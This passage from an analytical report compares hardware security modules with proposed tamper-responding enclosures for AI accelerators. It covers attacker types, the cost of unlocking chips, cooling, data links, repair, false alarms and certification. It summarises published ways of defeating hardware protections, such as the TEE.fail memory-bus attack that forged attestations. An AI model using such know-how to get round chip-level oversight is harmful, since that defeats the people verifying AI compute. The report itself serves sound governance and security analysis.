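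The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) made public a classified study of the losses, the US Navy and NSA's *EP-3 Damage Assessment*. According to the study, the crew left 16 encryption devices on board, having erased their keys but not destroyed the devices. They threw about 95% of the paper keys and codebooks out of the aircraft and tore up the rest by hand. US experts later showed they could reassemble paper torn this way, and China kept some of the pieces.

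The US Navy and NSA nevertheless rated the damage to US encryption as low. Designers of encryption devices assume that an enemy will eventually capture one. The security depends on the key, which normally changes every day. The NSA replaced all but one of the exposed keys within 15 hours. The exception was a worldwide GPS key with about 250,000 users, which took until 12 April to replace.

The equipment for intercepting Chinese signals lacked this protection. Its designers had assumed that a crew would destroy it before capture. The crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive but had little training in doing so and left much of it behind. The Navy and NSA rated the damage to tactical eavesdropping on China as medium, meaning recovery would take a concerted effort.

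An AI accelerator resembles the interception equipment more than the encryption devices, because it is useful to whoever captures it. A regulator could prepare for lost signing keys by distributing replacements in advance, as the US military did, but the captor would still have the computing power.

The incident provides little evidence of how well an enclosure resists a state laboratory, because the crew had erased the keys by hand before anyone could try to open the devices. All 16 devices were also of types that other countries had already obtained, and parts for one of them had appeared on internet auction sites.

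### Four kinds of attacker on AI chips

Petrie and Aarne describe four situations in which somebody might attack a flexHEG enclosure.

| Purpose of the enclosure | Attacker | Covert or open | Likely scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | An AI company | Covert | A few trusted employees and a small number of chips |
| Treaty verification | A state | Covert | Hundreds of specialists |
| Treaty enforcement | A state | Either | Thousands of experts if open, and perhaps every chip the state owns |
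| Protection of model weights | An outside thief or a rogue employee | Either | One device may be enough |

A company that breaks domestic rules has to worry about whistleblowers, so it can tell only a few people. It might open a small number of chips and report them as lost. Petrie and Aarne compare this with Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped cars cheat on emissions tests. That case shows that a fairly large group can deceive a regulator for a time but can still be caught.

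In treaty verification, the state has to keep up the appearance of compliance. An open refusal would tell the other parties what they wanted to know. The state's main risk is that inspectors notice an opened chip, and this risk grows quickly with the number of chips. Suppose inspectors check a random 1% of chips and always recognise one that someone has opened. If the state has opened 50 chips, it has a 61% chance of escaping detection:

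0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

If the state opens 1,000 chips, its chance of escaping detection falls to about 0.004%. But if it hides its work well enough that inspectors recognise only one in ten of the opened chips they examine, that chance rises to 37%. The quality of the tamper evidence therefore matters as much as the number of inspections.

Treaty enforcement is harder because detection may not deter the attacker. A state could comply for years while it secretly looks for a way into the enclosure, then leave the treaty and open its chips within a few months.

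The enclosure has to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, even from a thief who does not mind being noticed, because the victim cannot get the weights back after noticing the theft. A spy would usually still prefer secrecy, so that the victim does not tighten its security. Petrie and Aarne do not label weight thieves as covert or open.

An enclosure does not have to be unbreakable in any of these cases. Petrie and Aarne argue that it is secure enough if breaking the rules costs most attackers more than they would gain. They compare this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which they credit with making secret violations costlier. But the Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which illustrates that a state may be willing to accept high costs.

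### What would it cost to unlock a chip?

A state that wants to free many accelerators from their rules pays first for research and then for each attempt. It also loses a chip whenever an attempt fails and the tamper response destroys the chip. Let F be the total cost of the research, N the number of chips it unlocks, c the cost of one attempt, s the share of attempts that succeed, and P the price of a chip.

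If half of all attempts succeed, the state needs two attempts for each unlocked chip and destroys one chip on the way. In general it needs 1/s attempts, of which (1 − s)/s fail. The cost per unlocked chip is therefore

F/N + c/s + P(1 − s)/s

Suppose the research costs $50 million, the state unlocks 100,000 chips, each attempt costs $2,000 and a chip costs $30,000. These figures are all illustrative assumptions. Petrie and Aarne say the cost of defeating an enclosure is difficult to estimate, and they give no figure.

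| Success rate | Research | Attempts | Destroyed chips | Total per unlocked chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $500 | $2,200 | $3,300 | About $6,100 |
| 50% | $500 | $4,000 | $30,000 | $34,500 |

Unlocking a chip costs about a fifth of the chip's price at a 90% success rate, but more than the chip's price at 50%. The cost equals the price at a success rate of about 54%. But a state that cannot buy unrestricted chips anywhere might value one at far more than $30,000, and would then go ahead even at a 50% success rate.

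Research adds little to the cost per chip at this scale. Doubling the research budget from $50 million to $100 million adds only $500 per chip, while reducing the success rate from 90% to 80% adds about $4,400. If the state wanted only 1,000 chips, however, the original $50 million of research would add $50,000 per chip.

Chips and time may limit the state more than money does. To end up with 100,000 unlocked chips at a 50% success rate, the state has to start with 200,000 and destroy half of them. It may be unable to replace them if other countries control the supply. At a 90% success rate, it would have to make about 111,000 attempts. If each took one workbench a day, 300 workbenches would need about a year, and the other parties to the treaty could use that time to respond.

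### Designing for a low success rate

These numbers are a reason to use a tamper response that destroys the accelerator. If the chip survived a failed attempt, the state could try again, and the cost at a 50% success rate would fall from $34,500 to $4,500.

State attackers are also a reason to vary enclosures from one unit to the next. If the sensors are in the same places in every unit, the attackers' technicians can practise until they rarely fail. The mesh layout varies between IBM 4765 devices, and AI enclosures could vary in the same way, so that experience with one chip would help less with the next.

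But attackers can raise their success rate through research. In the example, going from 50% to 90% saves about $28,400 per chip, or $2.8 billion for 100,000 chips. A state could spend more than 50 times the original research budget on better methods and still save money. If a small team destroyed half its chips while testing an enclosure, that would be weak evidence that a state would keep failing half the time.

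The calculation also assumes that the state has to open every chip. If a flaw in the guarantee processor's software let the state remove the rules by sending commands, each further chip would cost almost nothing to unlock. The total cost would then be little more than the cost of the research, or $500 per chip. The same would be true if all the chips depended on one shared secret, as pay-TV cards did.

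A thief who wants a company's model weights needs to succeed only once. The research costs about $50 million, and even several wrecked chips would add little to that. After finding a working method, the thief needs only a few more attempts to steal the next company's weights. A destructive response can still help if it erases the weights before the thief reaches them, but the price of the chip is no longer a deterrent. A company could make the theft harder by splitting the model across many enclosures, so that opening one would reveal only part of it.

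## What changes when the enclosed device is an AI accelerator?

A level 4 HSM uses about 23 watts. The newest AI accelerators use about 100 times as much power, exchange data more than 1,000 times as fast, and sit in racks that technicians expect to open for repairs. An enclosure would have to accommodate all of this as well as resist attack.

### A card and a rack

The 4770 is a plug-in card that IBM designed for level 4. The table compares it with Nvidia's Rubin GPU, an accelerator now in full production, and with the NVL72 rack, which holds 72 of those GPUs. The rack's size and maximum power come from *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, the specifications published by the server maker GIGABYTE.

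| | IBM 4770 card | Rubin GPU | NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum power | 23 W | About 2,300 W | 240 kW |
| Size | About 17 × 7 cm | One of four in a tray | 2.3 × 1.2 × 0.6 m |
| Data in and out | About 2 GB/s | About 3,450 GB/s | About 32,400 GB/s |
| Cooling | Air blown over the sealed module | Liquid | Liquid, arriving at 45 °C |
| Repair | Opening it disables it for good | Technicians can remove the tray | Modular trays |

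The card's data rate assumes that the four-lane connection IBM lists runs at full speed. The GPU's rate includes both NVLink, the fast connection between accelerators, and the ordinary network. Both figures come from Nvidia, though GIGABYTE lists a higher NVLink speed. The rack's rate counts only the network, because NVLink traffic stays inside the rack.

Accelerators have come to produce much more heat since the flexHEG report, which used the 1,200 W figure for Nvidia's B200. Nvidia first announced 1,800 W for the Rubin GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* cites an unofficial source that put the final figure at 2,300 W, and CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* lists the same number. AMD's rival MI455X was expected to use about 1,700 W.

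Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* plans for 227 kW of cooling for the whole rack, close to GIGABYTE's maximum. Nvidia expects to fit 40,000 of the GPUs into a 100 MW facility, or 2.5 kW per GPU including the rest of the facility's power use, so the racks presumably run below the maximum most of the time.

### Getting the heat out

The resin and plastic that protect an HSM also insulate it. When heat flows through a flat layer, the inner side is hotter than the outer side by

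ΔT = P × L / (k × A)

where P is the power, L the thickness of the layer, A its area and k its ability to conduct heat. For ordinary epoxy, k is about 0.2 watts per metre per degree.

Suppose that the card's 23 W passes through 3 mm of epoxy with an area of 100 cm². The inside will be about 35 °C hotter than the outside. A designer can live with that, or reduce it with a resin that conducts heat better. If an accelerator's 2,300 W had to pass through the same thickness over 50 cm², the formula gives 6,900 °C, so the chip would fail almost immediately. Even a plastic sensor mesh 0.1 mm thick, with no resin, would add 230 °C. (The areas and thicknesses are illustrative.)

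Petrie and Aarne therefore consider two positions for the barrier. It can go between the chip and its cooling plate, where it has to be extremely thin and conduct heat very well. Or it can go around both, in which case air or liquid has to carry the heat through the barrier.

Air cooling needs large openings in the enclosure. Supermicro sells an air-cooled server with eight 1,100 W Nvidia B300 GPUs, according to its brochure on Blackwell systems. If the air warms by 15 °C on its way through, removing just the GPUs' heat takes about half a cubic metre of air per second. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metallised foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, and using radio waves to detect changes in the foam's shape.

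Liquid cooling needs much smaller openings than air cooling. Water that warms by 10 °C can remove 240 kW at about 6 litres a second, which fits through a pipe 6 cm across at a moderate speed. But that pipe is still 200 times as wide as the 0.3 mm drill holes that PUF covers are designed to detect.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest cooling the chips with a closed loop inside the enclosure, which would pass its heat through a metal heat exchanger to a second loop outside. An attacker who opened the outer pipe would then reach a metal wall instead of the chips. Data centres already use such exchangers. HPE, for example, sells a cooling unit that serves up to four racks of an earlier Nvidia design, with one loop for the chips and another for the building. Moving the exchanger to the boundary of each enclosure would be new, and any pump or valve sealed inside would be another part that nobody could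 repair.

The temperature sensors would also need different settings. IBM allows the air around a working 4770 to reach 40 °C and warns that conditions outside its limits can trigger the tamper sensors and permanently disable the card. Nvidia's coolant enters the rack at 45 °C, before absorbing any heat. A sudden temperature change can indicate an attack, but an accelerator also heats up quickly when it starts a heavy job, and this must not trigger the alarm.

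### Every data link is an opening

An HSM receives short requests and returns short answers, while an accelerator working on a large AI model constantly exchanges intermediate results with other accelerators. Each GIGABYTE tray has ten fast network ports, four NVLink connectors, a management port and two USB ports, one of which is for a low-level console.

The wires have to pass through the sensor mesh, which leaves gaps, and they can also carry unwanted signals in both directions. A fast data link can't have a filter like the one on the 4758's power cable, because the filter would block the high-frequency signals that carry the data. Glass fibre would help because it doesn't conduct electricity, but it still needs a hole. The power cable also becomes harder to filter because it has to carry more current. The 4770 draws about 7 amps at 3.3 volts, while GIGABYTE's rack has a metal bar rated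 for 5,000 amps.

Anyone outside the enclosure can also read or change the data on the links. That could expose a company's model, or let an attacker feed the guarantee processor false information about what other chips are doing. The traffic therefore needs encryption and a check that nobody has altered it.

In Petrie and Aarne's design, each guarantee processor creates a temporary key for its outgoing data and sends that key only to approved chips. A chip without the key can't take part in the training run, so the design can also limit how many accelerators work together. Each sender uses a single key to save effort when it sends the same data to many chips, so an attacker who opens one enclosure can read the traffic of every chip that sends data to it and forge messages from those chips. Network switches that perform calculations on the data also need protection, because they must decrypt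 it first.

Petrie and Aarne estimate the computing work for Nvidia's H100, assuming 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte. For NVLink traffic of 900 GB/s, that is

900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of the chip's capacity. The slower connection to the rest of the server would need about 0.5%, and the accelerator's own memory about 11%. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce these costs. They look affordable for links between chips, and Nvidia already advertises security features that cover the entire Vera Rubin rack.

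### What an unenclosed server leaves open

Encryption without an enclosure has a poor recent record. Many servers offer "confidential computing", in which the processor signs attestations and encrypts a customer's data in memory so that even the server's operator should not be able to read it. But the memory sits in separate modules, and the operator can reach the wires that connect them to the processor.

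Three attacks published in 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, use a small device placed on those wires. The first two worked on servers with an older type of memory, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extended the approach to current Intel and AMD servers. The processors encrypt the same data identically each time it is written to the same place in memory, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. This was enough to recover Intel's attestation signing key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date.

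The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. With the stolen key, the team could make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. They also presented an attestation from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as their own, and ran AI workloads with no protection while passing Nvidia's checks.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that, for the same reason, AMD plans no mitigations. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that Nvidia acknowledged the issue and was preparing a statement.

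The makers' position is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own buildings. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it could not fix the encryption in existing processors with an update, and some users now check that a server is in a trusted location. Neither the makers' position nor the location check helps if the building's operator is the suspected attacker.

None of these attacks had to get through a tamper-responding enclosure, so they support the case for having one. They also affect what it should contain. An accelerator's main memory is in the same package as the chip, which makes its wires much harder to reach, but Chuang and colleagues got past the GPU's checks by attacking the ordinary processor beside it. If the guarantee processor relies on that ordinary processor, the enclosure has to contain the ordinary processor and its memory.

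### Chip, board, tray or rack?

| Boundary | Accelerators inside | What stays outside or passes through |
|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | The ordinary processor and its memory, and all links to other chips |
| Board | 2 | NVLink and network connections |
| Tray | 4 | Ten fast network ports, four NVLink connectors, management and USB ports |
| Rack | 72 | 180 fast network ports and the management ports |

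Power and heat have to cross the boundary in every case.

A boundary around the chip package exposes the most connections but gives an attacker the least room. Petrie and Aarne expect tampering with circuits on the chip itself to require advanced tools such as a focused ion beam. The factory could also add this protection before the chip passes through other companies. However, introducing it requires the chip maker's help and could take years.

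A rack is easier to enclose quickly, because the designers don't have to fit the barrier around a particular chip. Enclosing the rack also keeps the NVLink connections inside, which account for about 87% of the combined NVLink and network capacity. But a rack has a surface of nearly 10 square metres. Covering it with a single layer of conductors 0.3 mm apart would take about 32 km of conductor, compared with less than 100 metres for a card the size of the 4770. The radio-based detector described earlier might suit a large enclosure better. Fans caused problems in its published tests, but a fully liquid-cooled tray should not need them.

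If the enclosure holds a whole rack instead of a single accelerator, one successful break-in also frees 72 accelerators, so the work per accelerator falls by a factor of 72. A failed attempt can destroy all 72, so at a given success rate the attacker still loses the same number of chips for each one freed. Practice becomes much more expensive, which matters most to attackers with few racks.

Combining a chip-level barrier with a larger enclosure would avoid some of these compromises. Petrie and Aarne favour this approach because the outer enclosure makes it harder to bring tools close to the chip.

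### Repairs inside a sealed box

When an HSM fails, its owner can usually discard it and load the keys into another. But AI servers are built to be repaired. Under its warranty for a previous-generation Nvidia rack, HPE asks customers to replace some parts themselves and charges for travel and labour if they decline. The data drives can be changed while the machine is running.

Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model in 2024 gives some idea of how often hardware fails. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's figures of 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s, with hardware responsible for 78% of the unexpected ones. Some interruptions were planned, so hardware caused at most about 363. At that rate, a rack of 72 accelerators would have

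363 / 16,000 × 365 / 54 × 72 ≈ 11

hardware interruptions a year. A sealed tray of four would have about 0.6, and a single accelerator about 0.15. If the failures were independent, the tray would have a 54% chance of getting through a year without one, while the rack would have almost none.

Some interruptions may need only a restart, and some faults would have been in cables or switches outside a sealed unit. If only a quarter of the 11 interruptions a year needed a physical repair, a rack would lose the use of about 11 parts over four years. If all of them did, it would lose 44. Losing 11 might be tolerable with spare accelerators inside, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, but losing 44 would ruin most racks.

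The network design also affects how disruptive a failed accelerator is. In an NVL72, the accelerators connect through central switches, so the others can keep working if one fails. Google's chips connect to their neighbours in a grid, where a single failure causes more disruption.

These estimates come from a chip two generations old, and Nvidia's specifications for the Vera Rubin rack do not include a failure rate. Newer racks have more reliability features, but they run hotter and contain more parts. Large operators must have much better data from their own repairs, which anyone designing a sealed rack would need.

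The alternative is to let technicians open the enclosure under supervision, but that reintroduces the threat of a dishonest maintenance engineer, which HSM makers spent years trying to exclude. A sealed tray may be the best compromise. Staff could remove a faulty tray without opening it and send it to a supervised repair centre, though they would lose the use of its four accelerators until it came back.

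### False alarms across a whole fleet

A false alarm that destroys an accelerator also looks like a violation, so somebody has to investigate it. Suppose that an agreement covers 100,000 sealed devices and the inspectors can handle one false alarm a month. The highest acceptable rate is

12 / 100,000 = 0.00012

per device per year, or one false alarm in about 8,300 years of operation. That is more than 1,000 times lower than the rate of hardware interruptions in the Llama 3 estimate.

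There is little public evidence on whether HSMs meet this standard. IBM publishes the temperatures, humidity and air pressure that the 4770 can tolerate, but not how often its sensors give false alarms within those limits. FIPS certificates do not cover reliability either. To show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate was below 0.00012 per device-year, a maker would need about 25,000 device-years without a false alarm. Tens of thousands of HSMs are in use, so the industry may have enough experience to check this, but only if makers and customers pooled their records.

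Larger enclosures do not make the target easier to meet. If 100,000 accelerators sit in about 1,400 racks, the same alarm rate per enclosure produces fewer alarms to investigate, but each alarm destroys 72 accelerators. For losses to stay at no more than 12 accelerators a year, each rack could still average at most 0.00012 alarms a year, even though it has a much larger surface and far more pipes and cables.

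Adding sensors also makes false alarms more likely. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the tamper response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the alarm at a single point. With ten such sensors, each would have to misfire a tenth as often as a single sensor to keep the overall rate of false alarms the same. The designer could reduce false alarms by requiring two sensors to agree, but then an attacker might need to disable only some of them.

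The averages also assume that false alarms happen independently. A cooling failure could heat thousands of accelerators at once, and if heat triggered permanent destruction, an operator could lose a whole data centre in minutes. A safer design would shut the accelerator down when the temperature rises and reserve destruction for signs that somebody has cut the enclosure. An attacker would then try to use heat or cold to disable the destruction mechanism without triggering it.

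A limit of one false alarm a month may be stricter than necessary. If cost were the only concern, operators might accept far more. Petrie and Aarne guess that a 1–2% cost increase would be a significant burden in typical conditions, and 5% if regulation required it. A false alarm rate of 1% a year would destroy 1,000 of the 100,000 accelerators annually, which is expensive but perhaps bearable. It would also produce about 20 investigations a week, and a real attack could easily go unnoticed among them.

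### Erasing a key and stopping a chip

IBM designed the 4770 HSM to become "permanently inoperable" when it detects tampering. An AI treaty may need accelerators to do the same, but an HSM is easier to disable. Its purpose is to use secret keys on behalf of people who trust it, so without its keys and its proof of identity it has no value as an HSM, even if every circuit still works.

To multiply numbers, an accelerator needs electricity, cooling, firmware, instructions and data, and none of these has to be secret. Checking that firmware comes from the manufacturer, for example, requires only the manufacturer's public key. After a tamper response erases the private keys, the chip can no longer prove its identity or decrypt messages from other protected chips. But an attacker who replaces the guarantee processor and connects the accelerator to ordinary equipment may still be able to train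 a model on it.

How hard it is to bypass the guarantee processor depends on where it sits. Petrie and Aarne describe an "interlock" through which all of the accelerator's data must pass. If the interlock is built into the chip, an attacker has to rebuild microscopic connections that carry terabytes a second. A modified network card is quicker to introduce, but an attacker might replace it with a normal one.

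Encrypting the firmware under a key derived from a PUF enclosure would help protect a chip that is switched off. But a running chip has already decrypted its firmware, and damage to the enclosure has no effect until the device next measures it. Petrie and Aarne note that deriving the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, and suggest adding sensors that respond in milliseconds.

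Preventing the theft of a model from a running accelerator poses a similar problem of speed. An HSM's keys fit in a small memory that loses its contents quickly. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory, and overwriting it at the full rated speed of 19.2 TB/s would take at least 15 milliseconds, during which the power would have to stay on. That is fast enough to stop an attack with a drill but not one with an explosive charge. The chip could instead encrypt everything in its memory, so that erasing one small key would be enough, but this is the most expensive encryption option that Petrie and Aarne considered.

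The tamper response has to damage the chip to stop it from computing, and it must do this to every accelerator in the enclosure. The methods that Petrie and Aarne list include capacitors, which a manufacturer could add to existing designs, and antifuses, which should be harder to repair or avoid. But the manufacturer has to design the chip around antifuses from the start.

Either method needs its own energy source, because an attacker can disconnect the power first. Capacitors charged during normal operation will slowly drain in a warehouse or on a ship. A battery could keep them charged, but then the accelerator would have the same storage and shipping problems as a battery-backed HSM.

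A destructive response is also harder to test. A FIPS laboratory can erase an HSM's keys, confirm that they are gone and load new ones, but each test of a destructive response destroys an accelerator. To show with 95% confidence that the response fails in fewer than 1% of chips, a manufacturer would have to test it on about 300 chips without a failure, and repeat the test after any significant change to the chip. Engineers would also need to try to repair the destroyed chips, since a chip that fails to start may still be repairable.

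## How do the numbers and costs compare?

One 100 MW data centre can hold about 40,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which is comparable to the number of HSMs in use worldwide in 2020. An accelerator costs far more than a payment terminal, so its maker can afford a much better enclosure. The bigger expenses come later, when owners repair sealed accelerators and laboratories test each new design.

### Units, prices and holders

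| | HSMs | Payment terminals | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in use | Tens of thousands (2020 estimate) | At least tens of millions (rough guess) | Millions (rough guess) |
| Yearly shipments | Thousands (calculated) | Millions (rough guess) | Millions (rough guess) |
| Unit price | About $2,000 for an IBM 4765 (2020) | $300 (assumption) | $30,000 (assumption) |
| Cost of the enclosure | Less than the HSM's price | Unknown, but low | Unknown, since flexHEG is still a proposal |
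| Service life | 5–10 years | Approvals last 10–12 years | About 4–5 years for leading AI work (estimate) |
| Usual holder | Banks, governments and cloud companies | Shops | Cloud and AI companies |

None of the unit figures comes from a proper count. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, the source for the number of HSMs and the price of the 4765, mentions both only in passing. If 30,000 HSMs are in use and each lasts five to ten years, makers have to replace 3,000 to 6,000 a year. Nvidia's figure for a 100 MW facility implies that a million Rubin GPUs would need 2.5 GW of data centre capacity.

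The figure for the accelerator's service life comes from the research institute Epoch AI, cited by Petrie and Aarne. Epoch AI estimates that a generation of chips stops being useful for training leading models 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. If a new generation launches every year, each one stays useful for that training for roughly four to five years after its own launch. Owners can still use older chips for less demanding work.

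### Strong enclosures in small numbers

Few companies make level 4 enclosures, and they sell to a small market. Payment terminals sell in far larger numbers, but a paperclip and a needle were enough to defeat two widely used models. Anderson notes that the biggest markets for smartcards, phone SIMs and bank cards, need only moderate physical protection, because breaking one card exposes only one account.

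This pattern may reflect customer demand more than limits on manufacturing, so it doesn't show that a factory couldn't make a million good enclosures a year. A bank buying HSMs for compliance may not know how much weaker level 3 can be than level 4, so it has little reason to pay extra for level 4. A terminal maker has to compete on price, and its product protects somebody else's money.

On the other hand, no maker is known to have done so, and some of IBM's methods would be awkward at that scale. IBM shipped the 4765 in insulated boxes with the alarm already armed, which would be hard to do with millions of heavy accelerators.

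### A security chip in every server

In 2020 Anderson estimated that Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS each had about 2,000 HSMs, with Google catching up. He expected three cloud companies to take over most of the work from thousands of banks. He also expected chips to replace the HSMs, because the companies guard their data centres anyway.

Microsoft says its Key Vault service began using HSMs with level 2 certificates soon after launching around 2015. *Azure Managed HSM and Azure Key Vault Premium are now FIPS 140-3* (chenkaren, 2025), a post on the company's security blog, announced that both of its central HSM services had reached level 3. But servers had to contact those HSMs over the network. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) says this caused scaling problems and was impractical for some workloads. Microsoft therefore designed a small security chip, the Azure Integrated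 HSM, and put one in every new Azure server in 2025.

Microsoft's presentation does not give the number of chips, but it mentions more than 400 data centres. If each received 1,000 new servers, a figure chosen only for illustration, Microsoft would have installed 400,000 chips, 200 times Anderson's estimate for its central HSMs.

Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* (2026) describes the chip as "engineered to meet" FIPS 140-3 level 3. The chip has tamper detection, but level 3 does not require sensors around the whole device. The protected area is tiny and excludes the server's main processor, its memory and any accelerators. According to Microsoft's *Azure Integrated Hardware Security Module overview*, the chip is a local cache for keys, which are lost when the customer's virtual machine reboots. Customers pay nothing extra for the chip, so it must be cheap enough for Microsoft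 to absorb the cost.

Microsoft was probably using the chip widely before it was certified at level 3. NIST issued a certificate on 14 August 2026 for a product called "Microsoft HSM Cryptographic Module", the name used in the audit report that Microsoft links to. *The HSM Battle for the Cloud* (Menting, 2026) had described the chip as certified at level 3 on 28 May, up from level 2 the previous October, but sec-certs shows the product still waiting for a review on 17 June.

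Microsoft makes the Azure chip in large numbers and aims for level 3, which fits the pattern but is weak evidence that large numbers cause weak protection. Microsoft owns the servers and guards the buildings, so it has little need for a sensor mesh. It also chose level 3 for its much smaller central services.

Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that Nvidia's H100 accelerator is certified at FIPS 140 level 2, which requires no tamper response.

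The nearest product to a sealed AI server is the ENFORCER SRX1 from Private Machines, the maker of the ENFORCER R1 and R2. *Private Machines*, a page in the software company HashiCorp's partner directory, calls it the first cloud-ready server with a level 4 certificate and says outsiders cannot get at the data even with physical access. These are sales claims, but they describe an enclosure around a working computer and not just a key store. Private Machines does not appear to have published its sales, so the product shows that such an enclosure can exist but does not show that anyone can make millions of them.

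### What an enclosure adds to the price

An enclosure that is too expensive for a terminal can be a minor expense on an accelerator. The table assumes prices of $300 for the terminal and $30,000 for the accelerator, and uses Anderson's figure of $2,000 for the HSM.

| Cost of the enclosure | Share of a terminal's price | Share of an HSM's price | Share of an accelerator's price |
|---|---|---|---|
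| $20 | 7% | 1% | 0.07% |
| $300 | 100% | 15% | 1% |
| $1,500 | 500% | 75% | 5% |

Petrie and Aarne's rough limits on the increase in a whole data centre's cost are 1–2% in typical conditions, 5% under regulation, and 20% for an enclosure with high-level support. For a $30,000 accelerator, these percentages come to $300–600, $1,500 and $6,000. The allowance per accelerator would be somewhat larger, because the data centre's cost also includes buildings, networks and power equipment.

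The price of the IBM 4765 gives a rough upper limit on the cost of a small enclosure. If IBM sold the whole device for $2,000 without making a loss, the mesh, potting and sensors cost less than $2,000, which is under 7% of the accelerator's price. If IBM usually charged more, the limit is higher.

Making more units would reduce part of the cost per unit. If an enclosure costs $10 million to develop, its maker has to recover $1,000 per unit on sales of 10,000, but only $10 per unit on sales of a million. Destroying 300 accelerators, at $30,000 each, to test the tamper response would cost $9 million, or $9 per chip over a million chips.

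An accelerator can't use an HSM's enclosure, however, because it produces far more heat. A sealed tray or rack would need heat exchangers and protected openings, whose cost is unknown. A 5% allowance for a rack of 72 accelerators would be $108,000. That could pay for a lot of engineering, but there is no comparable product whose price would show whether it is enough.

### The costs of running a sealed fleet

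Suppose a company owns 100,000 accelerators, worth $3 billion, in 25,000 sealed trays of four. At the failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 training run, a fleet this size would have about 15,000 hardware interruptions a year. If a quarter of these need a physical repair, the company would have to open or throw away about 3,800 trays a year.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost | Share of the fleet's price |
|---|---|---|---|
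| Enclosures | $1,500 per accelerator | $150 million once | 5% |
| Throwing away faulty trays | $120,000 per tray | $460 million a year | 15% a year |
| Spare trays, if staff repair faulty ones | Each repair takes 30 days | $38 million once | 1.3% |
| Inspecting every tray once a year | One working day per tray, at $1,000 | $25 million a year | 0.8% a year |

Only Meta's failure data are measured, and they come from H100s. The other figures are assumptions, but the comparison between repairing and discarding doesn't depend much on them. Within four years, discarding every faulty tray would cost about 60% of the fleet's original price, far above even the 20% limit.

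Supervised repair is much cheaper. About 315 trays would be away at any one time, so the company would need that many spares. But the repair centre would have to open 10 or 11 trays a day, reseal them and rearm their sensors, while someone who understands the work watches. The table leaves out the cost of running the centre. Some trays might also keep working with three good accelerators, so the owner could postpone repairs.

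Inspection looks affordable by comparison. Checking all 25,000 trays once a year would take about 114 full-time inspectors, assuming each checks one tray a day and works 220 days a year. Checking a random 1% would take one inspector 250 working days. Having to X-ray the trays or cut some of them open would raise the cost, and finding enough inspectors whom rival governments trust could be harder than paying them.

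The cost of cooling is harder to estimate. The owner of an ordinary server can replace a cooling plate or pump when a better one becomes available, but the owner of a sealed tray would have to wait for a supervised repair or the next approved design. The maker would also have to keep redesigning the enclosure as new accelerators produced more heat.

Delay could cost more than the materials. If an enclosure delayed a new accelerator by three months, the chip would lose about 5–6% of the four to five years it is useful for leading AI work. That loss might cost the owner as much as a $1,500 enclosure.

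### Testing a new chip every year

ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that FIPS 140-3 certification can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months, including the laboratory's work. The time matters much more to an accelerator maker than the money, since $200,000 spread over a million chips is only 20 cents each. If testing began when the chip went on sale, the certificate would arrive after 30–60% of the chip's useful life for leading work had passed. With a new design every year, laboratories would also be testing two or three generations from the same maker at once.

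ABI Research made its estimate when NIST's own queue was close to two years long, and the queue has since shrunk. Lawlor (2025), from a testing laboratory, reported in October that 236 products were in NIST's process and repeated a forecast that the queue would disappear by mid-2026. The forecast was nearly right, since few products on NIST's list were still waiting for a review to begin at the end of November 2026.

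Microsoft's security chip received its certificate 140 days after it first appeared in sec-certs' records. According to sec-certs, a component of Amazon's server cards had been listed for at least 377 days by June 2026. Neither figure includes the laboratory testing that came first.

Nvidia hardware has been certified both long after it came into use and while it was still new. Meta was already training Llama 3 on H100s in 2024, but the H100 wasn't certified until July 2026, when a chip two generations newer was already in production. The dates don't show how long the evaluation took, because they don't include when Nvidia applied. In November 2026 NIST certified the "Vera PSC", a module named after the processor that Nvidia pairs with the Rubin GPU. A small component of a current system can therefore get a certificate while the system is still new. Testing a complete enclosure around the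 accelerator would be a much larger job.

Makers could save time by giving laboratories prototypes before the chip goes on sale. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that a major change to an Nvidia design takes about three years from design to release, which would leave room for an 18-month evaluation. The laboratory would have to check that later changes had not weakened the protection. Makers could also reuse a guarantee processor for several generations, so that only the enclosure and its connections needed new tests.

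Skilled people may be scarcer than money. Lawlor estimated that the validation programme had only about 15 staff, who handle everything from software libraries to disk drives. Anderson wrote in 2020 that people skilled in reverse engineering chips were harder to find than the equipment. He also expected the move to the cloud to push down HSM prices until the makers lost their engineers' expertise. If he was right, the people who know how to build and test strong enclosures may be leaving the industry just as AI chip makers start to need them.

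Even a fast evaluation would leave many older chips in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the guarantee hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Protected accelerators would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones in leading AI development, including the time for older chips to become obsolete. If manufacturers began at the start of 2027, the transition would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding enclosures to existing accelerators could be faster, but it would leave less time for testing.

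## What do proposals for governing AI chips take from this record?

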